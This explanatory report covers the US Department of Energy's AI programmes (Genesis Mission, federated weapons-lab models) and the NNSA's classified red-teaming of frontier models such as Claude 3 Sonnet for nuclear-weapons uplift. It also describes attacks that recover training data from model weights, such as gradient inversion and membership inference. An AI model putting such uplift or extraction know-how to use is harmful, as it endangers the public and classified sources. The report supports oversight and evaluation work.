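# The US Department of Energy as builder of AI systems and classified evaluator of frontier models

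## The Department of Energy, its laboratories and its two AI roles

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is the cabinet department that handles energy policy, a large share of the country's basic physics research, and the design and upkeep of its nuclear weapons. It owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. DOE has two roles in artificial intelligence. It builds AI systems, chiefly through the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), also tests private companies' AI models in classified settings to find out whether they could help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological one (a device that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion).

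Both jobs answer to one Secretary of Energy, and both depend on knowledge that the department's laboratories have been building up since the 1940s.

### How an energy department came to have weapons designers

The Department of Energy's weapons work predates its role in energy policy. Its *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) traces the department's origins to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves and the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence set up a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the bomb. After the war, Congress debated whether the military or civilians should control atomic power. In 1946 it chose a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime plants and laboratories.

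Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave the regulation of nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave weapons, naval reactors and energy research to a separate development agency. In 1977, during an energy crisis, Congress merged that agency, including its nuclear weapons designers, with several other energy offices to form DOE, which opened on October 1.

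Weapons work also accounts for many of the supercomputers. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and since then the laboratories have had to check that ageing warheads still work by inspecting them and simulating them on computers. According to the Department of Energy's national security web page *AI*, the NNSA now speeds up these simulations with surrogate models. A surrogate is a neural network that learns from the output of a slow physics simulation and then approximates new results much faster.

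Other DOE machines serve civilian science. DOE has paid for basic research in applied mathematics and computer science since the 1960s, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). So when AI became useful to scientists, the department already had the computers, the data and people who knew how to use them.

### The Office of Science, the NNSA and the contractors

The organisation chart that the Department of Energy (2025) issued in November 2025 shows three under secretaries, for energy, science and nuclear security, below the Secretary and a deputy.

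The Under Secretary for Science is responsible for 13 of the 17 laboratories and for the Office of Science. In 2024 that office conducted most of the department's basic research and oversaw ten laboratories, on an appropriation of $8.24 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described a reorganisation that created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum under the same under secretary and left the NNSA largely unchanged. In March 2026 the Office of Science merged or moved several of its parts, according to McKenzie's *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* (2026).

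The other large part of DOE is the NNSA, which Congress created in 1999 as a "semi-autonomous" agency within the department. It keeps the nuclear stockpile safe and working, tries to stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, and supports the Navy's ship reactors. It oversees the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), four production plants and the Nevada test site. The last of the 17 laboratories, Savannah River in South Carolina, has long worked for the department's environmental clean-up office.

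The NNSA is less independent than the term "semi-autonomous" suggests. Its head has his own statute, but he is also DOE's Under Secretary for Nuclear Security and works under the direction of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The one DOE body with real independence is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas, oil and electricity transmission. By law, nobody elsewhere in the department, including the Secretary, can supervise or direct the commission's employees. Congress could have given the NNSA the same independence but did not.

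Hardly any of the laboratory scientists are civil servants. The *Corporate Overview* counted about 15,700 federal employees in 2024 and more than 95,000 contractor employees. In an arrangement that goes back to the Manhattan Project, the government owns each laboratory site, and a university, nonprofit or company runs it under what DOE calls a management and operating contract. The only exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal staff run.

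The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category described for Congress in Gallo (2026), *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. An FFRDC does long-term work that neither the government nor an ordinary contractor could do as well. Its staff are outside the civil service, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply, which was much of the reason for creating FFRDCs. It also gets unusual access to government data and to other companies' proprietary data. In return, federal rules require it to be objective, to be free of organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to its sponsoring agency.

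Two facts from Gallo's list of the contractors matter for DOE's work on AI. First, three weapons laboratories account for half of the federal research money spent by all 16 contractor-run laboratories, though not all of their research is on weapons. In the 2024 fiscal year Sandia spent about $4.6 billion, Los Alamos $3.9 billion and Livermore $2.2 billion, out of a total of $21.3 billion. Second, a few operators are involved in many of the laboratories, across both weapons and science. Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory outright, appears in the names of the contractors at Oak Ridge, Idaho and Savannah River, and is a partner in the group that runs Los Alamos. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley and is another of the Los Alamos partners.

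### What the NNSA is testing for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was near the frontier in the spring of 2024 but is far from it now. Government documents since June 2026 also use "covered frontier model", a narrower term, unrelated to nuclear weapons, for models that the National Security Agency selects for their ability to attack computer systems.

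Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. In nuclear red-teaming, experts pose as malicious users and try to get the model to help with weapons. The NNSA began doing this with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

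The testers want to measure uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a report on a chemistry test for AI models, defines uplift as the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Explaining nuclear fission to a physics graduate gives no uplift, since any textbook would do as well, but spotting the error in the same graduate's weapon design would give a lot. A tester therefore has to know which answers are correct, which are already public, and which would get a bad actor past a step they would otherwise be stuck on.

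For nuclear weapons, that knowledge is mostly Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has formally released it. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, regardless of who came up with it or where, whereas most other government secrets become classified only when an official decides they should be.

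If a company's model produces a page on weapon design, its safety staff probably cannot tell whether the page is right, and a weapons designer who can tell is not free to explain it to them. Marina Favaro, who then led national security policy at Anthropic, alluded to this problem when she told Axios that Washington has "unique expertise" for judging some of the national security risks that AI systems pose. The best argument for giving the NNSA the job of evaluating models is that few others have both the knowledge and the legal right to use it.

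### Builder, evaluator, customer, regulator

A government body can stand in several relations to an AI model, and DOE stands in more than one of them.

With Genesis, DOE took on the role of builder on a large scale, which gives it a stake in the success of the systems it makes. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department promised to connect all 17 laboratories and draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, heads the programme, so it sits on the civilian side. But the NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said at the launch that his agency would also use AI to strengthen the nuclear deterrent, which makes the agency that tests other developers' models a builder as well.

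A customer buys or licenses a model and comes to rely on it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to give their employees the most advanced frontier models "without delay". His definition of those agencies is broad enough to include the NNSA. He also told the Secretary of Energy to work with private partners to develop AI for national security missions through Genesis, and the companies whose models need testing are the obvious candidates.

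DOE says that, through the NNSA, it leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The Commerce Department's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models for a wider range of dangers. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, which DOE also uses, and it does not imply superhuman ability.

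The NNSA does not regulate AI models. No published order or statute lets it block a model's release, and DOE describes the NNSA's role only as testing and assessing them. In Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president asked developers to let the government see certain models before release, but added that nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can decline, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusals by major developers among the ways the scheme could leave gaps.

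The federal government can halt a model, but that power lies with the Commerce Department, not the Department of Energy. On June 12, 2026, Commerce, worried about cyberattacks, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce most likely relied on export control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes, though the department had not published its legal basis.

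The Atomic Energy Act lets the government go to court to stop people spreading Restricted Data. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against a magazine, *The Progressive*, that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No court seems to have decided whether the Act would cover a model that can work out weapons information, as opposed to a magazine that prints it. Even if it did, the Justice Department would have to sue and a judge would have to agree, so an NNSA finding could at most start the process.

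An evaluator without formal power can still have a lot of influence. If weapons scientists privately tell a company that its model gives real help with a bomb, the company has strong reasons to fix the model. But that influence depends on the quality and candour of the scientists' report, which the public cannot read. Anthropic did not disclose what the 2024 tests found. Outsiders would have little means of noticing if the NNSA were too lenient or too harsh with a company.

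### The main dates

The department's testing role developed under President Biden, and the Genesis Mission began under President Trump. The government documents behind the testing have not lasted. The two most important were an executive order of October 2023 and, a year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

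| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which includes a task for DOE: build tools for evaluating AI models |
| April 2024 | The NNSA starts red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios |
| October 24, 2024 | The White House issues its national security memorandum on AI, with classified nuclear testing of models among the tasks |
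| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the October 2023 order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes |
| November 24, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14363, and the Department of Energy launches the Genesis Mission |
| June 2, 2026 | The White House issues Executive Order 14409, with voluntary pre-release access to models for cyber testing |
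| June 5, 2026 | The White House replaces the October 2024 memorandum with NSPM-11 |

A presidential order now in force supports DOE's work as a builder of AI systems, but the basis for its role as evaluator is less clear. President Trump has withdrawn both of the Biden documents, and neither of the June 2026 texts, as published, refers to testing models for nuclear risk, so the public orders do not show what he currently requires of the testers. NSPM-11 does provide for a classified annex, which may contain a new instruction to the NNSA, and DOE still lists adversarial testing against nuclear threats among its activities.

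The Department of Energy builds AI with private companies, has orders to adopt those companies' best models quickly, and also judges for the government whether the same models are safe in the area where mistakes could be worst. This raises the question of whether one department can both build and judge AI without one job distorting the other. Testers might go easy on a firm whose model their own laboratory wants, or a laboratory might learn things from a confidential test that help it build its own AI. It is about as plausible that the testing is good because of this arrangement, since people who have never worked on weapons would be poor judges of weapons advice.

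## Building AI for science: the Genesis Mission

Trump established the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He directed DOE to train AI models on the enormous stock of data that federal agencies hold from decades of funding experiments and simulations. He also directed it to build AI agents, programs that work through a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, to test hypotheses and automate some routine research work.

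DOE proposed a forerunner to Genesis, FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), in 2024 under President Biden. Trump's order is about building and using AI. It has provisions on cybersecurity and on outside partners' access to data, but none on the NNSA, on testing commercial models for nuclear risk, or on conflicts of interest between DOE and the companies it works with.

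### Who is in charge

The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE and lets him delegate daily management to a senior political appointee. That job went to Darío Gil. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership", which mostly means bringing in other agencies and issuing guidance to them.

The White House and the Department of Energy (DOE) differ on who leads the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as "led by the White House". DOE's first-anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), describes DOE as leading it and coordinating with the science adviser. DOE's account seems more accurate, because DOE built the shared software and ran the main funding competition.

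The order gave neither office any money. An executive order cannot provide new funding or legal authority, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, and Trump made many of the tasks "subject to available appropriations". How much of Genesis DOE can build depends on Congress and on what companies are willing to contribute.

### The platform and its deadlines

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, a single system through which researchers are supposed to reach everything they need. The Secretary has to provide six things, as far as is practicable:

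- computing power, from both laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services, on a scale that can train large models as well as run them
- AI agents and related software that explore possible designs, assess experimental results and automate workflows
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for particular sciences (a foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks after one expensive round of training)
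- secure access to datasets, including companies' proprietary data and synthetic data from DOE's own computers
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct, such as robotic laboratories

DOE is building the Genesis Mission platform through two overlapping groups of laboratories. The American Science Cloud provides shared computing, storage and data services, and a consortium called ModCon develops models. Sixteen early model-building teams, on subjects such as magnetic fusion, quantum magnets and the power grid, shaped the platform's requirements, according to exhibition slides from the Department of Energy (2026). ModCon also builds tests for scientific models, so it does much of the checking itself.

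The model-building extends to the weapons side of the department. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes a models team with experts from all 17 laboratories and work across DOE and the NNSA. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NNSA's own part is classified AI development.

Trump set a series of deadlines, which he counted in days from the signing.

| Due | Task | Outcome |
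|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges | DOE unveiled 26 in February |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Internal task, with no duty to publish |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets securely | Internal task, with no duty to publish |
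| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Internal task, with no duty to publish |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report on progress to the president | The report goes to the president, with no duty to publish |

The 60-day task appears to have been roughly on schedule. The order gave the science adviser another 30 days to review and expand the list, which runs to late February, and DOE published the 26 challenges that month.

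There are only hints about the three internal tasks. The 120-day task included a cybersecurity plan. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil told reporters in February that his teams were already using AI to attack their own systems and then defend them. This suggests that people were working on the problem, but it does not show that the Secretary had a plan by March 24.

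The 270-day deadline is the most important because it is the only one that called for a working system. DOE presented the platform a month early at a summit in Washington, but in a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The director of Savannah River, whose laboratory had a small part in the work, said he looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". Trump had asked the Secretary only to "seek to" demonstrate a working version, so DOE can fairly claim to have met the deadline, although a recorded video is weak evidence that the platform works for people who did not build it.

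The video mostly showed how researchers get access to the platform. Those at any partner institution, including private companies, sign on once with their existing identity. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said that single sign-on was the problem Genesis's technical director had most wanted to solve, and that it was as much an administrative challenge as a technical one. Users then choose a model from what DOE calls the Model Access Gateway, generate a key and start work, without a separate purchase for each project. They can also reach laboratory datasets and simulation agents, and connect their own tools. The gateway includes frontier models, so the platform distributes commercial AI within the government's science programme as well as hosting the models that DOE builds.

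### From data to a result

Most Genesis projects use some version of the same method, training models on the output of simulations. The laboratories already run some of the best simulations in the world, and Gil hopes to use their output this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The NNSA already does this with its surrogates for warhead simulations.

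AXIS, a project led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, focuses on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics that are hard to separate because they are so alike chemically. The team wants ligands (molecules that attach to metal ions) that bind a chosen rare earth and release it when the voltage changes. A plant could then use electricity to extract the metal from American sources.

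There are far too many possible molecules for chemists to try them all, so the project uses AI to shorten the list. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* reported the steps as described by Oak Ridge, a partner in the project. Chemical language models, which learn from written representations of molecules much as a chatbot learns from sentences, propose candidate ligands. Scientists then test the candidates in laboratory experiments and with neutron beams, which can reveal how a molecule has arranged itself around the ion. This should yield a small number of molecules that work, though a bad suggestion from the model wastes some laboratory time.

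A fusion project comes closer to the NNSA's approach. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is leading work on a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real machine) of its SPARC device. The team will train surrogates fast enough to use in the control room, so operators can plan the next fusion pulse sooner. Errors matter more here because people will act on the predictions quickly.

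Speed is also the main selling point of GridFM 2.0, the power-grid project that Brookhaven National Laboratory leads. DOE says it will simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. A scenario might be a heatwave in which one power station fails while a particular line is down for repair. Ordinary planning software solves the physical equations for each case, while a surrogate skips that step, with some loss of accuracy. DOE's fact sheet describes the project in one sentence, without details of the training data or the error rate. A sensible planner would presumably use the model to search for dangerous scenarios and then check the worst ones with the slower software.

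In Prometheus, a broader project, Idaho National Laboratory and 31 partners will apply AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear power plants. Prometheus is probably the three-year, $60 million nuclear project that FedScoop reported as the largest of the July awards.

None of these projects has results yet. DOE chose the first of them in July 2026 and announced the awards for AXIS and SPARC on October 8. Its anniversary fact sheet describes GridFM 2.0 and Prometheus in the future tense. The Phase II teams are supposed to scale up work that had already shown promise, but it will take years to find out whether AXIS yields a usable ligand.

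### The first year in DOE's own figures

In its fact sheet, DOE reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year, and an increase from 26 to 33 challenges. These figures measure activity more than results. Some of the new challenges are subdivisions of old ones, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), so the increase is a little smaller than it looks. One new challenge is to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents.

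Most of the projects came from a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026. DOE received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, which it says is twice the response to any previous comparable call. In July it chose 278 of them, or about 1 in 18. Universities lead 168 of those, DOE and NNSA laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Although companies lead few of the July projects, more companies than universities or laboratories took part in them, and DOE required the larger teams to have a private-sector partner.

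The awards total more than the original call offered. FedScoop put the July awards at about $250 million. In October, the department added 12 large projects worth $159 million, along with six small ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The total is more than $400 million, so DOE seems to have found extra money, some of it perhaps for later years.

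Another milestone on DOE's list is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It has more than 4,000 AMD processors and entered the November 2026 ranking of the world's fastest computers at number 14, with about a sixth of the speed of Frontier, an older Oak Ridge machine, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). The comparison is a bit unfair to Lux because the ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, which physics simulations need. AI training can use less precise numbers, which Lux's processors handle far faster.

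AMD supplied nearly all the parts for Lux and a share of the funding. Half of the machine's time goes to Genesis projects, including the design of fusion plants and long-range forecasts of river flow for power stations in the Tennessee Valley, and the other half is for sale. AMD and DOE agreed to build Lux shortly before Trump signed the order, though DOE presents it as an achievement of Genesis's first year.

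The largest figure is the $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing that DOE says it has "secured" from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium. DOE set up the consortium in February 2026 to match companies, universities and laboratories, and TechWerx administers it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). It had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November.

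Very little of the $2.5 billion appears to be cash. The companies have committed computing time, access to their models and tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text). Eleven companies account for $2.4 billion of the total, and about 70 per cent of that comes from Nvidia ($1 billion), AMD ($500 million) and OpenAI ($200 million), according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. If the companies valued their gifts at the prices they charge customers, the gifts could cost them much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all contributors, so DOE now takes gifts from three developers of the kind of model that its weapons agency tests.

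Other federal agencies have promised more than $5 billion. The Defense Department planned over $200 million for the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion for the next. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities, announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for preparing datasets.

DOE's overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is not in Trump's order and seems hard to measure. The order more modestly requires the annual report to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", which is probably more useful for judging progress.

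### Genesis-Science-1 and the open models

Most of the models above are specialised tools, but DOE also wants a general one for scientists. On August 7, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce what it calls open-weight models for science. Arcee AI is building the first, Genesis-Science-1.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that are set during training and determine how it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send in questions over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, though its developer may keep the training data private.

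The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for wanting an open model. A laboratory may need to run a model inside its own network, adapt it to a narrow field, or keep exactly the same version for years so that others can repeat the work. A company that controls access to its model can change or withdraw it at any time. But an open model comes without the controls a company would put around its own, so each laboratory has to set up its own permissions, testing and audit logs.

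Arcee is a small San Francisco company that previously worked mostly on adapting other people's models. It built its whole 2025 line of models, called Trinity, for about $20 million, including salaries (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). The largest has 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for any one token. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, says he wants to catch up with Chinese open-weight models, an area where he thinks the United States "dropped the ball".

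Under the plan that Arcee AI (2026) announced in July, the company finds the computing power, prepares the data, and trains, evaluates and releases the model. DOE's scientists supply material from the laboratories, define the research tasks, design the tests and judge whether the results are sound. Universities, companies and other laboratories can also offer data, and reviewers run five checks on each offer, including scientific fit and legal rights.

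Arcee plans to train the model in what it calls workbenches, which recreate the often messy conditions of scientific computing, with the code, partial results and failures left in. A researcher may, for example, inherit an old Fortran program, unfinished simulations and contradictory logs, and have to decide what to trust and what to run next. The model has to plan the work, recover when a tool breaks, change course when the evidence changes, and leave a record that another scientist can check. People still approve decisions on safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have blanket access to DOE's systems.

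By late November 2026 there was no sign that Arcee AI had released the model. The company has said that the release will include the weights, a technical report and some public examples of the workbenches. The public has a fairly detailed plan, but no weights, list of training data or test scores. The schedule was tight from the start, and selected contributors of basic scientific text and code had two weeks between the first application deadline and the due date for their material.

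DOE has published at least one smaller product, Genesis Agent Skills. It is a free set of instructions that help AI coding tools with scientific work, posted on a public website in October, and it includes guidance on safety and on evaluating agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back, so any check for dangerous knowledge has to happen before release. DOE reviews the laboratory material before it goes into training, which should keep classified data out. But a model can also piece together harmful answers from public sources, and Arcee's announcement does not mention testing the finished model for nuclear or other weapons risks. DOE may well intend to do so, and it has weapons scientists who could run the test.

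### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Gil answers most questions about the pace of Genesis by saying he needs more money. "We are limited by funding," he said. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and that both chambers turned the request down. A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. DOE has been running on a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels until December 11.

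Some scientists worry that Genesis takes money from other research, including DOE's own. Reports circulated in 2026 that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He rejected them in an interview with Zhang (2026) for the American Institute of Physics, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He had told FedScoop in February that he was not pushing high-energy physicists to drop their subject and "do AI", only asking every field to take AI seriously. That statement is about scientific priorities, and a programme manager could follow it and still move money to Genesis.

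The complaint is plausible because Trump gave DOE an ambitious programme without funding, and Congress then refused most of the increase. Under a stopgap budget, new programmes have to be funded from roughly the same total as old ones. This does not show that Gil's office cancelled anyone's grant to pay for Genesis. Settling that would require the Office of Science's spending by programme before and after November 2025, with the Genesis awards marked, including those that continue research DOE was already funding.

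The worry also extends to the government as a whole. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, said the $293 million call was good but came alongside a proposed 55 per cent cut to the NSF. The NSF had about $8.8 billion in each of the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and Trump requested $4.0 billion for 2027. Ramzanali said the NSF had funded some of the research that led to today's AI, and that the next advance could come from biologists or mathematicians as easily as from AI specialists.

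An NSF spokesperson told Liu that the two agencies' work was complementary, and Congress had not agreed to the cut. The cut would take $4.8 billion a year from the NSF, about 16 times the amount of the March call and much more than anything in dispute inside DOE. The NSF has pledged more than $500 million to Genesis, and it would have to pay any unpaid part of that from a budget reduced to $4.0 billion.

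## Building AI for nuclear weapons work

The NNSA, which tests companies' AI models for nuclear risk, also builds and runs AI for its own weapons work. The weapons laboratories have trained a shared language model on their internal data, and they run OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer. In 2026 they used AI to help design a flight test vehicle. Many details are secret, and most public information comes from the NNSA and its laboratories, which want the work to look good.

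### One model, three laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia hold large collections of technical data that aren't on the internet, so commercial models have never trained on them. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads the shared model project, says commercial models often do poorly on questions about the NNSA's work. A common remedy is to let a model look up relevant documents as it answers, but that requires giving it the documents, which the laboratories can't easily share, even with each other.

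Instead they tried federated learning, which sends the model between sites while each site keeps its own data. By December 2025 they had a prototype called Chandler. The NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme paid for it. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the purpose is to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes more than a decade.

Training works like this:

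1. Every laboratory starts with the same open-weight model. The teams have used versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data and its own computers, which changes the weights a little differently at each site.
3. Each laboratory sends its new weights, but none of its data, to a central server over an encrypted connection.
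4. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back to all three laboratories, which start the next round from it.

The usual method, federated averaging, gives more influence to a site with more data. For three sites, the server calculates every weight in the model as

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values that the three sites arrived at, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of data they trained on, and n is the total.

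In a simpler case with two sites, site A has 300 million tokens of text and site B has 100 million, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. One weight starts the round at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.60 at site A and to 0.40 at site B. The new shared value is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. A plain average would have been 0.50, the same as the starting value. The server computes this weighted average for each of the billions of weights.

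The proportions matter because the laboratories' data is uneven. Sandia's first internal dataset had about 150 million tokens, according to *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of slides from one of the project's researchers. The slides don't give the other two laboratories' totals or the proportions the server uses.

### How well it works

The laboratories tested the method on public data first. They took about two billion tokens of scientific papers published after the Llama models' training cutoff, so the models would not have seen them, and split the papers evenly three ways. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 hours in one place and 28 hours with federated training, including some time waiting for the computers to become free. Sandia needed 15 hours to train on its third alone, so coordination used up much of the time that working in parallel could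 have saved. The federated run of the 70-billion-parameter model was unfinished when Carlson presented his slides in August 2026.

He says the test was meant to show whether a federated model is as good as one trained in a single place, but he reports only training times and no scores. Better evidence comes from DOE's civilian laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry problems across four supercomputers, each with a different kind of problem. Over eight rounds the model's loss, a measure of its error on test questions, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model consistently beat the ones each site trained alone. This is encouraging for the weapons laboratories, which also specialise in different things, but their decades of internal documents are much messier than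 chemistry exercises.

Carlson reports that early software struggled to hold several copies of a large model in memory at once, a problem the developers have since fixed. Training on the AMD processors that Livermore uses often timed out. The sites also have to stay connected throughout a run, although they are idle for most of it, and a lost connection can end the run. He concludes that barriers to widespread use at the laboratories remain.

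Kotevska and colleagues say the laboratories have deployed the system on classified computers, including Livermore's El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026, and used it to train models on the three laboratories' own data. The researchers call this data "proprietary", but they mention a "classified portion" of the work that nobody outside the NNSA's facilities can reproduce. The laboratories have not published the models' sizes or scores, who uses them, or what mistakes they make.

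### Why the weights may be secret too

Data kept on site can still leak through a model trained on it. The model can memorise passages and repeat them in response to the right question. Training also changes the model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights from before and after a training round can search for text that would have produced the change, which researchers call gradient inversion. Membership inference is a more limited attack that tries to determine only whether a particular document was in the training data.

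If the shared model memorised the exact dimensions of a weapon part from a Los Alamos report, someone at Livermore could get them by asking the model, even though Livermore never received the report. That is much less serious than a leak to a foreign government, but the laboratories presumably don't want every user to have access to everything. A thief who copied the final model would get something from all three laboratories at once. If someone could extract a weapon design from the model's weights, they would presumably count as Restricted Data.

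One defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single document affects the weights very much, but the noise tends to make the model worse. Kotevska and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated improved versions of the technique only in controlled settings, and that nobody has reliably measured how much leaks from shared weights in a system of this size. Sandia says it is still working on ways to stop the model memorising its data.

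For now the laboratories rely mostly on rules. The executives who run the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme at the three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding on data management and the transfer of model weights. Its text does not appear to be public. According to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories also review the risk before they release a model, though the paper has no details of how they do this for the weapons data.

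### OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer

The weapons laboratories also use commercial models. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia processors, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. On August 28, the NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models were running on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories.

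The NNSA listed research on ageing plutonium and on guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses.

*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an essay by NNSA administrator Brandon Williams, describes a project that used a commercial frontier model. Unlike ChatGPT used over the internet, the model runs on classified computers with no connection to outside networks, and only the US government sees its answers. The laboratories' licence also lets them run the model with guardrails "specially configured" for national security work. Weapons scientists have to ask detailed questions about warhead design that a company would want its public model to refuse.

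The NNSA said Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing how well the company's models reason before installing them on Venado, a classified machine. It also said that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". It did not list the applications, separate weapons work from civilian science, or report any errors.

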